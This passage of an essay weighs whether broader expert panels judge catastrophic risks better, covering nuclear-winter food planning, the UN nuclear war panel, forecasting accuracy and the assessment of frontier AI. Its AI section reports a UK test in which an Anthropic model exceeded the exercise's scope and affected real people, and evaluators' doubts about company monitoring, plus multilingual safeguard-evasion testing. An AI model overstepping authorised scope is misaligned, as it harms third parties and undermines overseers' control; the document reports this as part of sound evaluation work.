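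Other recent work identifies needs that would differ by region. According to the review of the field, bombed countries would produce less fertiliser and pesticide, which would reduce harvests beyond the effects of the cold. ScienceBlog's *What Happens to Our Food If the Bombs Drop?* reported that global maize production fell by up to 80 per cent in a Penn State simulation, and that the researchers called for emergency kits of fast-growing, cold-tolerant seeds. Someone would have to choose the seeds for each region's soils and seasons.

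Including more agronomists from more countries won't fill every gap, though. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) reports that few studies have looked at how extra ultraviolet light would affect land plants and animals in the altered climate after a nuclear war. No farmer has experience with that combination of light and climate. Plant scientists would first have to run experiments, which they could do in any country with the equipment.

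### Planning for it in Argentina and New Zealand

National studies can go into more practical detail than global models. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales' *Food Security in Argentina in the event of an Abrupt Sunlight Reduction* (2023) gives the fullest account of how such a study came about. The Spanish-speaking network compared Latin American countries on likely food production in a nuclear winter, supply chain strength and quality of government. It chose Argentina, which is in the temperate south, grows a lot of food and could export some to its neighbours.

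The team interviewed 11 people, including foreign specialists in emergency food and Argentine experts on plants, algae and fish farming. The foreign specialists advised on how to model Argentina and which measures to prioritize, while the Argentines helped judge which foods could work there. The resulting plan would divert animal feed and biofuel crops to people, move hardy crops to new areas, build simple greenhouses, revive the seaweed industry and convert paper mills to make sugar from plant fibre. It also listed the offices that could act, down to the national directorate for drinking water.

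The official in charge of Argentina's disaster management system wrote in a foreword that the national plan didn't cover this threat, and invited the network to join the system's civil society council. A foreign team could have calculated Argentina's calorie shortage, but it would have had more trouble finding the right officials and getting one of them to write a foreword.

The gains could be large. *Resilient food solutions to prevent mass famine during a nuclear winter*, a modelling study of Argentina, estimates that with 150 million tonnes of soot the country would have only 1,500 kilocalories per person a day without adaptations. With them, it could produce 7,800 to 14,000, or three to six times what its people need. The range is wide because much would depend on how well the country carried out the adaptations, during what would probably be the worst economic crisis in its history.

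New Zealand looks even better placed at first. According to the University of Otago, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson identified five island countries that could probably feed themselves even in an extreme nuclear winter: New Zealand, Australia, Iceland, Vanuatu and Solomon Islands. In a later paper with Marnie Prickett, they calculated that New Zealand's main food exports contain 3.9 times as much energy as its people eat. If exports fell by 61 per cent, the drop in production in their worst case, they would still cover the population's needs about one and a half times.

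But most of that exported energy is in dairy products, which need fuel at every stage from farm to factory. The NZ Herald reported the paper's warning that a lack of imports could cause New Zealand's agriculture to collapse. A post about the paper, *Risk and resilience in the face of global catastrophe* (2023), adds that the surplus depends on finding robust solutions for fuel and transport. A global crop model would rank New Zealand near the top without accounting for its vulnerability to a diesel shortage.

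These studies also give reason not to copy the IPCC's geographic categories. In a nuclear winter, the useful distinctions are between cold and mild climates, food exporters and importers, and countries with and without their own fuel. Tallies of IPCC authors count New Zealand and Australia as part of the Global North, but in this scenario they have more in common with Argentina than with Germany. Vanuatu and Solomon Islands have few researchers, yet they are among the places where people might survive. A panel that balanced North and South in the usual way could easily have no expert from any of the five islands.

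### The UN panel on nuclear war

The United Nations now has a scientific panel on this subject and has tried to give it a broad membership. Ireland and New Zealand, as part of a coalition of 48 countries, introduced the resolution to create the panel, according to the Program on Science and Global Security's *Sébastien Philippe at the United Nations* (2025). The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December 2024. UNA-UK, a campaigning group, reports that 144 countries supported it, including China and eight NATO members, while Britain, France and Russia voted against.

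The UN panel must examine the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war locally, regionally and globally, over periods from days to decades. The last UN study of this kind appeared in 1988. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, governments nominated candidates and the UN also made a public call. The Secretary-General then chose 21 people for their expertise, while also considering the balance between regions and between men and women. The panel must also hear from affected communities and other outside groups to understand local and regional perspectives.

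The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* lists members' workplaces. Five work in Europe, five in Asia (including one in Japan), three in the United States, three in Latin America, two in Africa, two in Australia and New Zealand, and one in Türkiye. Nine of the 21, or 43 per cent, work in the Global South if Türkiye is not counted among them, almost exactly the IPCC's current share. The panel also has the IPCC's weakness, since only two members work in poorer countries, Bangladesh and Nigeria.

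Nobody on the panel works in India or Pakistan, although a war between them is the standard example of a regional nuclear war. Some members do know places where they no longer live. Togzhan Kassenova, for example, works in the United States but wrote a history of nuclear testing in Kazakhstan and the harm it did to people. But an expert on Indian grain stocks or Pakistani hospitals would have been an obvious choice.

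Several members bring knowledge that global models lack, judging by the biographies in UNODA's *Members of the independent scientific Panel on the effects of nuclear war*. Thobela Nkukwana studies animal feed and works with South Africa's poultry industry. Hüseyin Yalçınkaya handles imports of animal products for the Turkish government. Karina Meredith has studied contamination from old nuclear activities in Australia. The panel also includes atmospheric scientists such as Georgiy Stenchikov, who worked on nuclear winter in the Soviet Union and later moved to Saudi Arabia.

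The panel first met in September 2025 and made Masao Tomonaga co-deputy chair, according to Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). Tomonaga survived the bombing of Nagasaki as a child and spent decades as a doctor treating and studying other survivors. Few people know more about what a nuclear weapon does to a city's population. But he told reporters that the panel hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". The 2022 model doesn't support that, since about 1.4 billion people would still have food in its worst case. People from affected communities often have strong views about what a report should conclude, and governments that voted against the panel will look for signs that it chose its conclusions in advance.

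TWAS, the academy of sciences for the developing world, reported that the panel's chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, told a General Assembly committee in October 2025 that the progress so far was encouraging. At the panel's consultation in New York in April 2026, participants asked it to include Indigenous perspectives, affected communities and younger researchers, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). The UN scheduled another session in Geneva for mid-September. The panel's report is due in 2027, so it is too early to say whether the broad membership has changed any findings. Regional estimates that the global modellers hadn't already made would be a good sign that it has.

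### Where local knowledge runs out

The panel's mandate covers the effects of a nuclear war but not its probability. That limit is sensible, because the people who know most about a catastrophe's effects in a region often have no special knowledge of how likely it is. The Argentine study cites estimates of about 1 per cent a year for nuclear war, 0.01 per cent for a supervolcano and 0.0001 per cent for a giant asteroid. If the probability of nuclear war were really 0.1 per cent, planning for lost sunlight would be worth only about a tenth as much. Regional knowledge, such as expertise in Argentine seaweed, does not help decide which estimate is right. Judging a probability with so little to observe is a separate problem, as is whether a broader group would do it better.

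For some hazards, the regional experts live near the source of the danger. Indian and Pakistani security analysts may understand how a border clash could escalate. Indonesian volcanologists monitor the country where Tambora erupted in 1815, causing famines elsewhere. This is a good reason to invite specific experts from those countries, but a weaker one for spreading seats evenly around the world.

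Vulnerability differs by country even in some scenarios close to the worst imaginable. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) assumes that no crops will grow outdoors and that the United States can't import anything. It presents this as a worst case for planning, probably more extreme than any likely disaster. Survival then depends on whether the country can start producing food without outdoor crops before its stocks run out. The answer would be very different for Chad or Nepal, and working it out would require knowledge of their stocks and factories.

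These differences stop mattering only when nobody can survive anywhere. Like the physics accident, a superintelligent AI that could defeat every government at once might be such a case, and knowing about one country's hospitals or harvests would then be little help. Liu and colleagues also describe slower dangers from AI, such as mass unemployment, automated cyberattacks and propaganda that leaves countries less able to cooperate. These would affect countries differently, and the people living in each country may be the first to notice the damage there.

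## Does a broader panel judge better when there is little to observe?

No record of past wars can show whether the yearly chance of nuclear war is closer to 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Estimates for engineered pandemics and advanced AI have the same weakness. People reach these estimates through arguments and models, and when a model needs a number that nobody has measured, someone has to use their judgement to choose one.

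Engineers can estimate the probability of a major accident that has never happened by breaking it into smaller failures, some of which have happened, and combining their probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. The method is harder to use on AI, because general-purpose systems can fail in ways that nobody has listed in advance. The smaller failures may also depend on each other. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related, and most current models assume that none are. Experts can fill some of the gaps, but Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 of them, report that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on.

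If so much depends on judgement, it seems sensible to ask a wider range of people. This can work very well, but only if the newcomers make different mistakes from the people already on the panel.

### How the IPCC grades its confidence

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a standard vocabulary for uncertain findings, which the IPCC kept for its sixth assessment. IPCC authors first grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two grades into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If they can put a probability on an outcome, they use a separate scale, on which "likely" means at least 66 per cent and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1 per cent.

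When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report both of those grades and give no level of confidence. They also shouldn't call something "about as likely as not" just because they have no idea how likely it is. Most claims about the probability of human extinction would have limited evidence and low agreement. Reporting that is honest, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to spend more on pandemics or on AI. The probability scale is also too coarse, since its lowest category covers both a 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in a million chance. Authors may give exact ranges instead, but only when they have enough information.

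Findings with weak support can also drop out of a report. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter on the IPCC's use of this language, reports that the fourth assessment noted the possibility of rapid ice-sheet flow but didn't assess it, although anyone building a sea wall needs to know about fast melting. The sixth assessment handled this better, according to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024). It published its main sea-level projections alongside others that included low-confidence ice-sheet processes, and described the physical events that would produce those outcomes. A panel on catastrophes could do the same with, say, an engineered pandemic, separating the well-understood steps from the speculative ones.

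A panel on extinction risk would need governments to approve its summary. When governments approved the physical science summary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's (IPCC) sixth assessment in 2021, Saudi Arabia's delegates slowed the session by repeatedly questioning statements that lacked calibrated terms or numbers. Such delegates could question nearly every line of a summary about extinction. Governments have been wary of the subject even within climate science. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements* reports that the IPCC put off deciding whether to hold an expert meeting on high-impact events and tipping points.

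A more basic problem with the agreement grade is that experts may agree because several independent lines of evidence point the same way, or because they read the same papers and had the same teachers. *Uncertainty* uses the term "judgement uncertainty" for uncertainty that comes from which experts do the assessment, and the IPCC generally doesn't assess it. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that authors write down their own estimates before any discussion. This stops the discussion from influencing those estimates, but it can't undo the influence of the papers and teachers the experts already share.

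### Forty judges can be worth fewer than two

Suppose that n people estimate the same quantity, such as the logarithm of a probability. Each person's error has variance s², and the errors of any two people have correlation r. The error of their average then has variance

s² [ r + (1 − r)/n ]

The variance of the summed errors contains n terms of s², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing by n² gives the formula. As the panel grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero but r does not change. If everyone also shares a bias of b, the average squared error rises by b², whatever the size of the panel.

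The last column of the table gives the number of fully independent judges, each with a variance of 1, whose average would be equally accurate.

| Panel | Variance of each judge (s²) | Correlation (r) | Variance of the average | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 similar people | 1 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 400 similar people | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 40 varied people | 1 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 3.1 |
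| 40 varied but less accurate people | 2 | 0.3 | 0.64 | 1.6 |

Adding 360 people of the same kind barely reduces the variance, while halving the correlation nearly halves it. But the gain shrinks if broader recruitment brings in people whose individual errors are larger. In this example, it disappears once the varied panel's members have about 1.9 times the variance of the original members.

The third row overstates the likely gain because it assumes that every pair of judges becomes less alike. A real panel is more likely to contain clusters of similar judges. If 39 members come from one network, with a correlation of 0.6, and one outsider has a correlation of 0.3 with each of them, the variance falls only from 0.61 to about 0.60. With four networks of ten people and the same correlations within and between networks, it falls to about 0.39, which is three quarters of the possible gain. Reserving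 one or two seats for outsiders will therefore do little to make the panel's average more accurate. An outsider might still spot a mistake and persuade the other 39, but the formula leaves this out.

The same arithmetic complicates the IPCC's agreement grade. The expected spread of opinions within a panel is s²(1 − r), so lowering the correlation from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the spread from 0.4 to 0.7. The varied panel would be more accurate on average, but its members would have to report less agreement, and so probably less confidence. A panel on existential risk should publish the spread and explain its sources, without treating it as a defect. Standring notes that the UN's biodiversity platform already makes more room for open disagreement than the IPCC does.

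### What makes people's mistakes differ?

Nobody can measure r for predictions of extinction, because nobody would be alive to score them if they came true. Forecasting tournaments are the nearest substitute. The largest on this subject was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on particular risks or "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier questions, mostly about events less than two years away. They forecast dozens of outcomes, explained their reasoning and earned money for persuading each other.

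According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster put these chances at 9 and 1 per cent. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

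Very few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think people may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views because no result would come soon enough to prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. Some participants blamed the format. One said that comments on their forecasts often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten the details. So an outsider may well fail to persuade the other 39, at least in writing.

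People who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. These subjects require different knowledge, so the pattern suggests that a general outlook affects all three estimates. That outlook may come partly from the effective altruism movement, which tries to use money and effort where they do the most good and has long worried about extinction. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. But the pattern doesn't prove bias, because someone with good reasons to think governments handle emergencies badly should expect more trouble from all three risks.

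By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, none of them about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, which supports asking many people. But the experts and the superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. Both groups had also overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Combining the groups couldn't cancel errors in the same direction, and the combined forecasts did no better than extending past trends.

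The results also show the danger of a larger s². Educated members of the public did much worse than the tournament's participants, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median. An organiser cannot just appoint the most accurate people either, because accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to views on long-term risk.

Some biases come from how a question is asked. In a related public survey, people who answered in odds put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Experts are probably less sensitive to this, but nobody tested this in the tournament. If a panel words its question badly, the wording may mislead people from every country in the same way.

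### Field, outlook and country

More recently, the institute has surveyed a panel of 339 AI experts about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found only small differences, rarely statistically significant, between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. Adding economists to a panel of computer scientists would therefore not have changed its answers much. Either the two fields share their mistakes or both are roughly right, and we can't tell which until the forecasts can be checked against what happens.

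Effective altruists were overrepresented here too: they were 28 per cent of those who answered but 14 per cent of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave them less weight, the overall results barely changed, which is good evidence that the movement's outlook wasn't shaping those forecasts. But the early surveys mostly asked about topics such as electricity use and scores on mathematics tests, and outlook could matter more for questions about extinction, which leave much more room for interpretation.

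In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel directly about catastrophes caused by AI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance of one by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and a 10 per cent chance if it was rapid. The estimate depends heavily on the speed of progress, which both groups in the 2022 tournament misjudged. The superforecasters were no longer always less worried than the experts. They gave a 70 per cent chance of a much smaller disaster by 2050, compared with 62 per cent from the experts and 35 per cent from the public.

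We can learn little about geography from this evidence, because two thirds of the experts who answered the first survey live in North America and the main comparisons are between professions. The best-known comparison between regions dates from 2016, when Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers how soon machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia gave even odds of this happening within about 30 years, while those who had taken theirs in North America gave even odds within about 74 years. Place of training was thus associated with a large difference of opinion about timing, not danger. The survey can't show whether the two groups' errors would cancel out.

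Economics provides a little evidence on accuracy. *Local vs foreign forecasters* compared economic forecasters' errors about countries they lived in and countries they didn't, and found that the foreigners' errors varied more. Living in a country can evidently make someone a better judge of its economy, for which new figures come out every few months. It is much less clear that living in a particular place helps someone judge an event that has never happened.

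It is plausible but unproven that a geographically broad panel judges better when there is little to observe. An organiser who wanted only accuracy would do better to look for people who trained in different places, publish with different colleagues and started out with different views of the risk. Many of them would come from other countries, but nationality alone wouldn't identify them, because many of the IPCC's Southern authors have worked mainly in Northern networks.

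A new panel could estimate r with little effort, though only for short-term questions. Before any discussion, each member could privately forecast some events due within two or three years, such as the number of large outbreaks or the results of AI safety tests. Once the outcomes were known, the organisers could check whether errors were more alike within countries, within fields or among people with similar views. The panel could then use the estimate in choosing its next members.

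Breaking a risk into steps, as engineers do, also makes local knowledge useful. Someone who knows how long a power grid in Pakistan or Peru would take to recover from an AI-enabled attack can supply that estimate without having to judge how likely the attack is.

### Whose losses count

A panel can't settle every disagreement by collecting better estimates. The IPCC's definition of deep uncertainty covers cases in which experts can't agree on how a system works, how probable its outcomes are, or how to value those outcomes. Averaging doesn't resolve disagreements about values, because there is no true answer for the errors to scatter around.

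During the IPCC's second assessment, published in 1995, some governments wanted to compare the costs of cutting emissions with the damage from warming, which meant putting a price on deaths. Economists often base that price on what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying, so it is higher in rich countries than in poor ones. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* reports that the dispute over this method disrupted the panel's work and convinced both IPCC authors and governments that science could not yet provide an objective global cost-benefit analysis. For the next four assessments, the IPCC largely left the decision about what level of climate change was dangerous to the political process.

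Work on catastrophes involves similar choices, which are easier to miss because they are part of the definitions. About 8 per cent of the world's people live in Latin America and the Caribbean, so a disaster that killed all of them and nobody else wouldn't meet the tournament's threshold of a tenth of humanity. The institute defined a smaller disaster as an event that caused at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. An event could kill 50 people anywhere, but $100 billion in damage will mostly occur in rich countries. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's law on the most advanced AI also uses about 50 deaths but sets the damage threshold a hundred times lower, at $1 billion. None of these thresholds is wrong, but each affects which dangers look large.

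The definition of existential risk contains an even bigger value judgement, because it includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who think humanity should eventually settle other planets might consider it a disaster if we stayed on a peaceful, stable Earth forever, while many others would be delighted with that outcome.

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the field had let a narrow group make such judgements for everyone. Its most influential approach, which they called "techno-utopian", combined the study of extinction with moral views about technology and the enormous value of future people. Few people hold those views. Cremer and Kemp also feared that anyone who thought the stakes were almost infinite might justify dangerous remedies, such as mass surveillance. They proposed separating the study of extinction from the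 ethics of humanity's future, borrowing more from established risk assessment, bringing more kinds of people into the field, and putting its policy recommendations under democratic control.

They also wrote that some colleagues had pressed them not to publish, partly for fear of upsetting funders. If researchers keep quiet to protect their grants, a survey of the field will overstate agreement, and new members who depend on the same funders may soon keep quiet too.

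Some critics replied that the moral views matter less than Cremer and Kemp suggest. If the chance of extinction this century is even 1 per cent, the expected deaths among people alive today are about 80 million, so nobody needs to care about the distant future to want to prevent it. This is a strong reply about extinction, but it doesn't help decide which futures without extinction count as existential disasters. Others said that the "techno-utopian" label lumped together people who disagreed with each other. A more practical worry is that voters may neglect rare disasters, and that people who haven't been born can't vote. Experts who care about the long term might protect future generations better than a democracy would, although nobody chose those experts and they can be wrong about what future people would want.

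The most serious objection to using diversity for this purpose is that publics and governments should decide contested questions of value, not a more varied set of experts. An economist from Nairobi has no mandate from other Kenyans, and may have more in common with an economist in London than with a herder in northern Kenya. Adding such experts to a panel could make the value judgements of a global professional class look like those of the world as a whole.

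This objection is right about who should decide, but the panel's composition still matters because somebody has to draft the definitions before others can argue about them. If every drafter comes from a country where a bad hurricane season causes $100 billion in damage, they may not notice that choosing that figure involves a value judgment. A few colleagues from poorer countries would probably notice sooner. They don't need to represent anyone to do that, and even one of them can be enough, whereas one person usually has little effect on an average.

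The experts could then hand over the choice by reporting the chance of losing 1, 10 and 50 per cent of the world's people, and showing separately what each scenario would do to each region. The IPCC has done something like this since 2001, when it sorted climate dangers into five "reasons for concern", such as extreme weather and the distribution of impacts, without combining them into one score. Citizens' assemblies could discuss which losses matter most without having to estimate probabilities, which the public does badly. Governments would settle the definitions of catastrophe when they approved the report's outline. They would need to do so in public, because a government with nuclear weapons or a large AI industry has its own reasons for preferring one definition to another.

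## Can countries without frontier AI help to assess it?

Few governments have a large AI industry to protect. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China produced 35, and those in the rest of the world produced 13. The United States also had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, while China had 15 per cent and all other countries together had 10 per cent. Private companies made 91 per cent of the notable models, so they make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

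These figures probably understate how concentrated the frontier is, since many notable models are far less capable than the best ones and some clusters may be secret. Parts of the supply chain are even more concentrated. ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs the ones used for AI. Each has 80 per cent or more of its world market.

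The usual count includes China in the Global South, so at least 35 of the 107 models, about a third, would count as Southern. That is close to the Southern share of authors in the IPCC's sixth assessment, even though frontier AI is not a broadly shared enterprise.

The numbers support an argument against a broad panel. An assessment needs people who understand its subject, and most people who understand frontier AI work for a few companies in two countries. On this view, an expert from Ghana or Peru could make the report more credible but would have to take the science on trust.

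### Climate models are expensive too

Hardly anyone in Ghana or Peru builds global climate models either. Most of these costly models come from Europe, North America, East Asia and Australia. About 50 groups in roughly 20 countries signed up for the sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, which supplied most of the global climate projections for the IPCC's sixth assessment.

Every group in the project runs the same set of experiments, such as one in which carbon dioxide rises by 1 per cent a year, and saves the results in the same format. A network of data centres then puts them in an archive that researchers can use without charge and without asking a modelling group for permission. A scientist in Accra can take 30 models' simulations of West African rainfall, compare them with rain gauge records and publish a paper on which models get the monsoon wrong. A group at the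 University of Cape Town has long specialised in working out what the global models imply for African regions. The archive holds many millions of gigabytes, so a slow connection is still a handicap.

This suggests that openness matters more than concentration. The scientist in Accra could still write the paper if three groups in one country did all the world's climate modelling and published everything, but not if 50 countries each had a model and kept the results secret.

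But the two are hard to separate in practice. Most climate modelling groups belong to national laboratories, weather services or universities. They use public money, and their standing rises when others use their results. An AI company loses some of its advantage when a rival learns how it trained a model. Frontier AI is therefore closed partly because companies build it, and having the same kind of company in 50 countries wouldn't open it up.

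Openness also has limits, as the dispute over the IPCC's mitigation scenarios showed. Because the numbers were public, critics could object to the projections for Africa, but they couldn't replace them without a modelling team. Similarly, if every AI company published everything, outsiders could find mistakes in the companies' safety tests, but most countries still couldn't train a model differently to see whether it behaved better.

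Climate scientists also have evidence that no modelling group controls. It comes from thermometers, tide gauges and satellites, and every country has some of it. In AI safety, the model is both the object of study and the source of the data, and a company owns it. Outsiders can observe what a released model does in the world, but they can't observe an unreleased one at all. Closing the archive would therefore harm climate science much less than closed models harm AI assessment.

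Opening the models fully would also carry a risk that climate scientists never had to consider, because an archived rainfall simulation can do little harm. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, researchers anywhere can study it. But the United Nations panel warns that other people can also retrain it for malicious purposes, and that the developer can then do almost nothing about it. This is a sensible reason for a company to withhold its weights, but it would need a different reason to withhold what it knows about their dangers.

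### What evaluators saw and could not publish

The clearest recent example involves Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside four companies would act without authorisation. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text notes. The later work at Anthropic was harder to publish in full.

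*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a fairly light review done for METR in October, based only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but made no cuts. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic claimed, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of its public report, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

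In November, METR published a much deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for catastrophic risk because people would have less time to notice and fix a dangerous system if AI were designing its successors. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that AI's part in the research probably explained most of the change.

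For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR interviewed staff and saw training metrics, figures on computing power, test scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. But the report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to leave out.

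The missing evidence seems to have mattered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had been steady apart from one jump, but that argument is hard to sustain once the internal models are included. He also notes that the redactions covered METR's analysis of what might slow the research down, which anyone forecasting the next two years would badly want to see. A panel working from public sources could easily have underestimated the speed of progress in October and overestimated the quality of the monitoring.

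The redactions don't show that Anthropic was hiding a danger. The commercial reason for them is believable, and the company allowed METR to publish an alarming conclusion. Full access would not have settled everything either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. In its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two groups interpreted much the same data somewhat differently, which is a reason to let a third group examine it.

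A British parliamentary committee has tried to help assess frontier AI. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November asking for the full METR report. On 4 December White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, declined to provide it, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The same day Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a good reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

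An independent researcher in San Francisco reads the same redacted text as one in Lagos, so nationality is not the only barrier. The IPCC's rules would keep the redacted material out of an assessment no matter who wrote it, because reviewers couldn't ask for a copy. A panel of 40 Californians would have the same documents as a panel from 40 countries, which weakens the argument that including more countries deprives a panel of its best evidence.

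The Californians would still have some advantages. Several would probably have worked at the companies, so they would know what to ask for, even if they couldn't repeat what they had seen. Their government also has more power over the companies. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and American legislators could at least try. British legislators can put pressure on a company that values its work with their government, but Ghana's parliament has much less to bargain with.

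The companies' choice of evaluators matters too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR now has access similar to an employee's, that SecureBio and Accenture are also working as evaluators, and that Anthropic is talking to Hugging Face, among others. None of the four is based in the Global South. Anthropic uses evaluators because some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Commercial secrecy alone is enough to exclude most of the world's experts, while keeping dangerous details secret is a separate problem with its own remedies.

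### Building, testing and assessing

Assessing the risk from a frontier model is a different job from building or testing one, though the argument against a broad panel treats all three as the same. Building a model takes chips, money and a large engineering team. Testing it takes access to the model and people who can design good tests. Assessing the risk takes people who can read the results alongside other research and judge how much they prove. In climate science, different people often do the equivalent jobs, and each job requires less than the one before.

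| Job | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Building | About 50 groups, mostly public | A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China |
| Testing | Anyone who can compare archived simulations with observations | The companies, outsiders they admit, and users of released models |
| Assessing | Volunteer authors from every region, using mostly published research | Anyone with the right skills, but using evidence that companies select |

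Britain shows that a country can test models it didn't build. The government's AI Security Institute still tests the world's most capable models before their release, according to a ministerial answer of 3 December in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). One of its tests produced some of the year's more worrying evidence about control. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The institute published its findings in August, and Anthropic's analysis followed in October, alongside an independent report.

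The case also shows that testing takes a lot of skill. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did then but no longer does. Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. A less experienced team might have made worse mistakes or failed to notice what the model had done.

Britain is also unusual among countries without a frontier company of their own. It is rich, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the institute has had years to build relationships with developers. According to the United Nations panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Even government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, and the companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own products. Britain differs from Ghana here mostly in staff and access, which are easier to provide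 than a domestic AI industry.

### Testing in ten languages

Wider participation can improve the tests, and language is the best-documented case. In 2025 Singapore led a joint exercise for the international network of government AI safety institutes. Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom also took part. They tested two models, both with downloadable weights, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

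The participants compiled more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Both a language model and people marked the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm. The automatic marks sometimes differed from the human ones, which matters because developers often rely on automatic marking to test at scale. The participants concluded that future tests needed translations adapted to local culture and clearer instructions for human reviewers.

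This would have been hard to learn without speakers of the languages. A literal translation of a harmful request may sound so odd that a refusal proves little, and only someone who knows the language well will notice. The models' weights were also public, so every institute could run the same tests without negotiating with a company, much as climate scientists use their archive.

The exercise is less informative about frontier AI. Closed models may have stronger safeguards, and most of the categories were ordinary crimes rather than catastrophes. The exercise also covered only ten of the more than 7,000 languages that people speak. The network's next exercise, on AI agents, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, but was mainly meant to improve testing methods.

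The United Nations panel also reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. Because people can translate, a safeguard that is weaker in one of those languages may be weaker for a determined user anywhere. If the safeguard is meant to stop someone making a weapon, the test results for Kiswahili matter to people everywhere.

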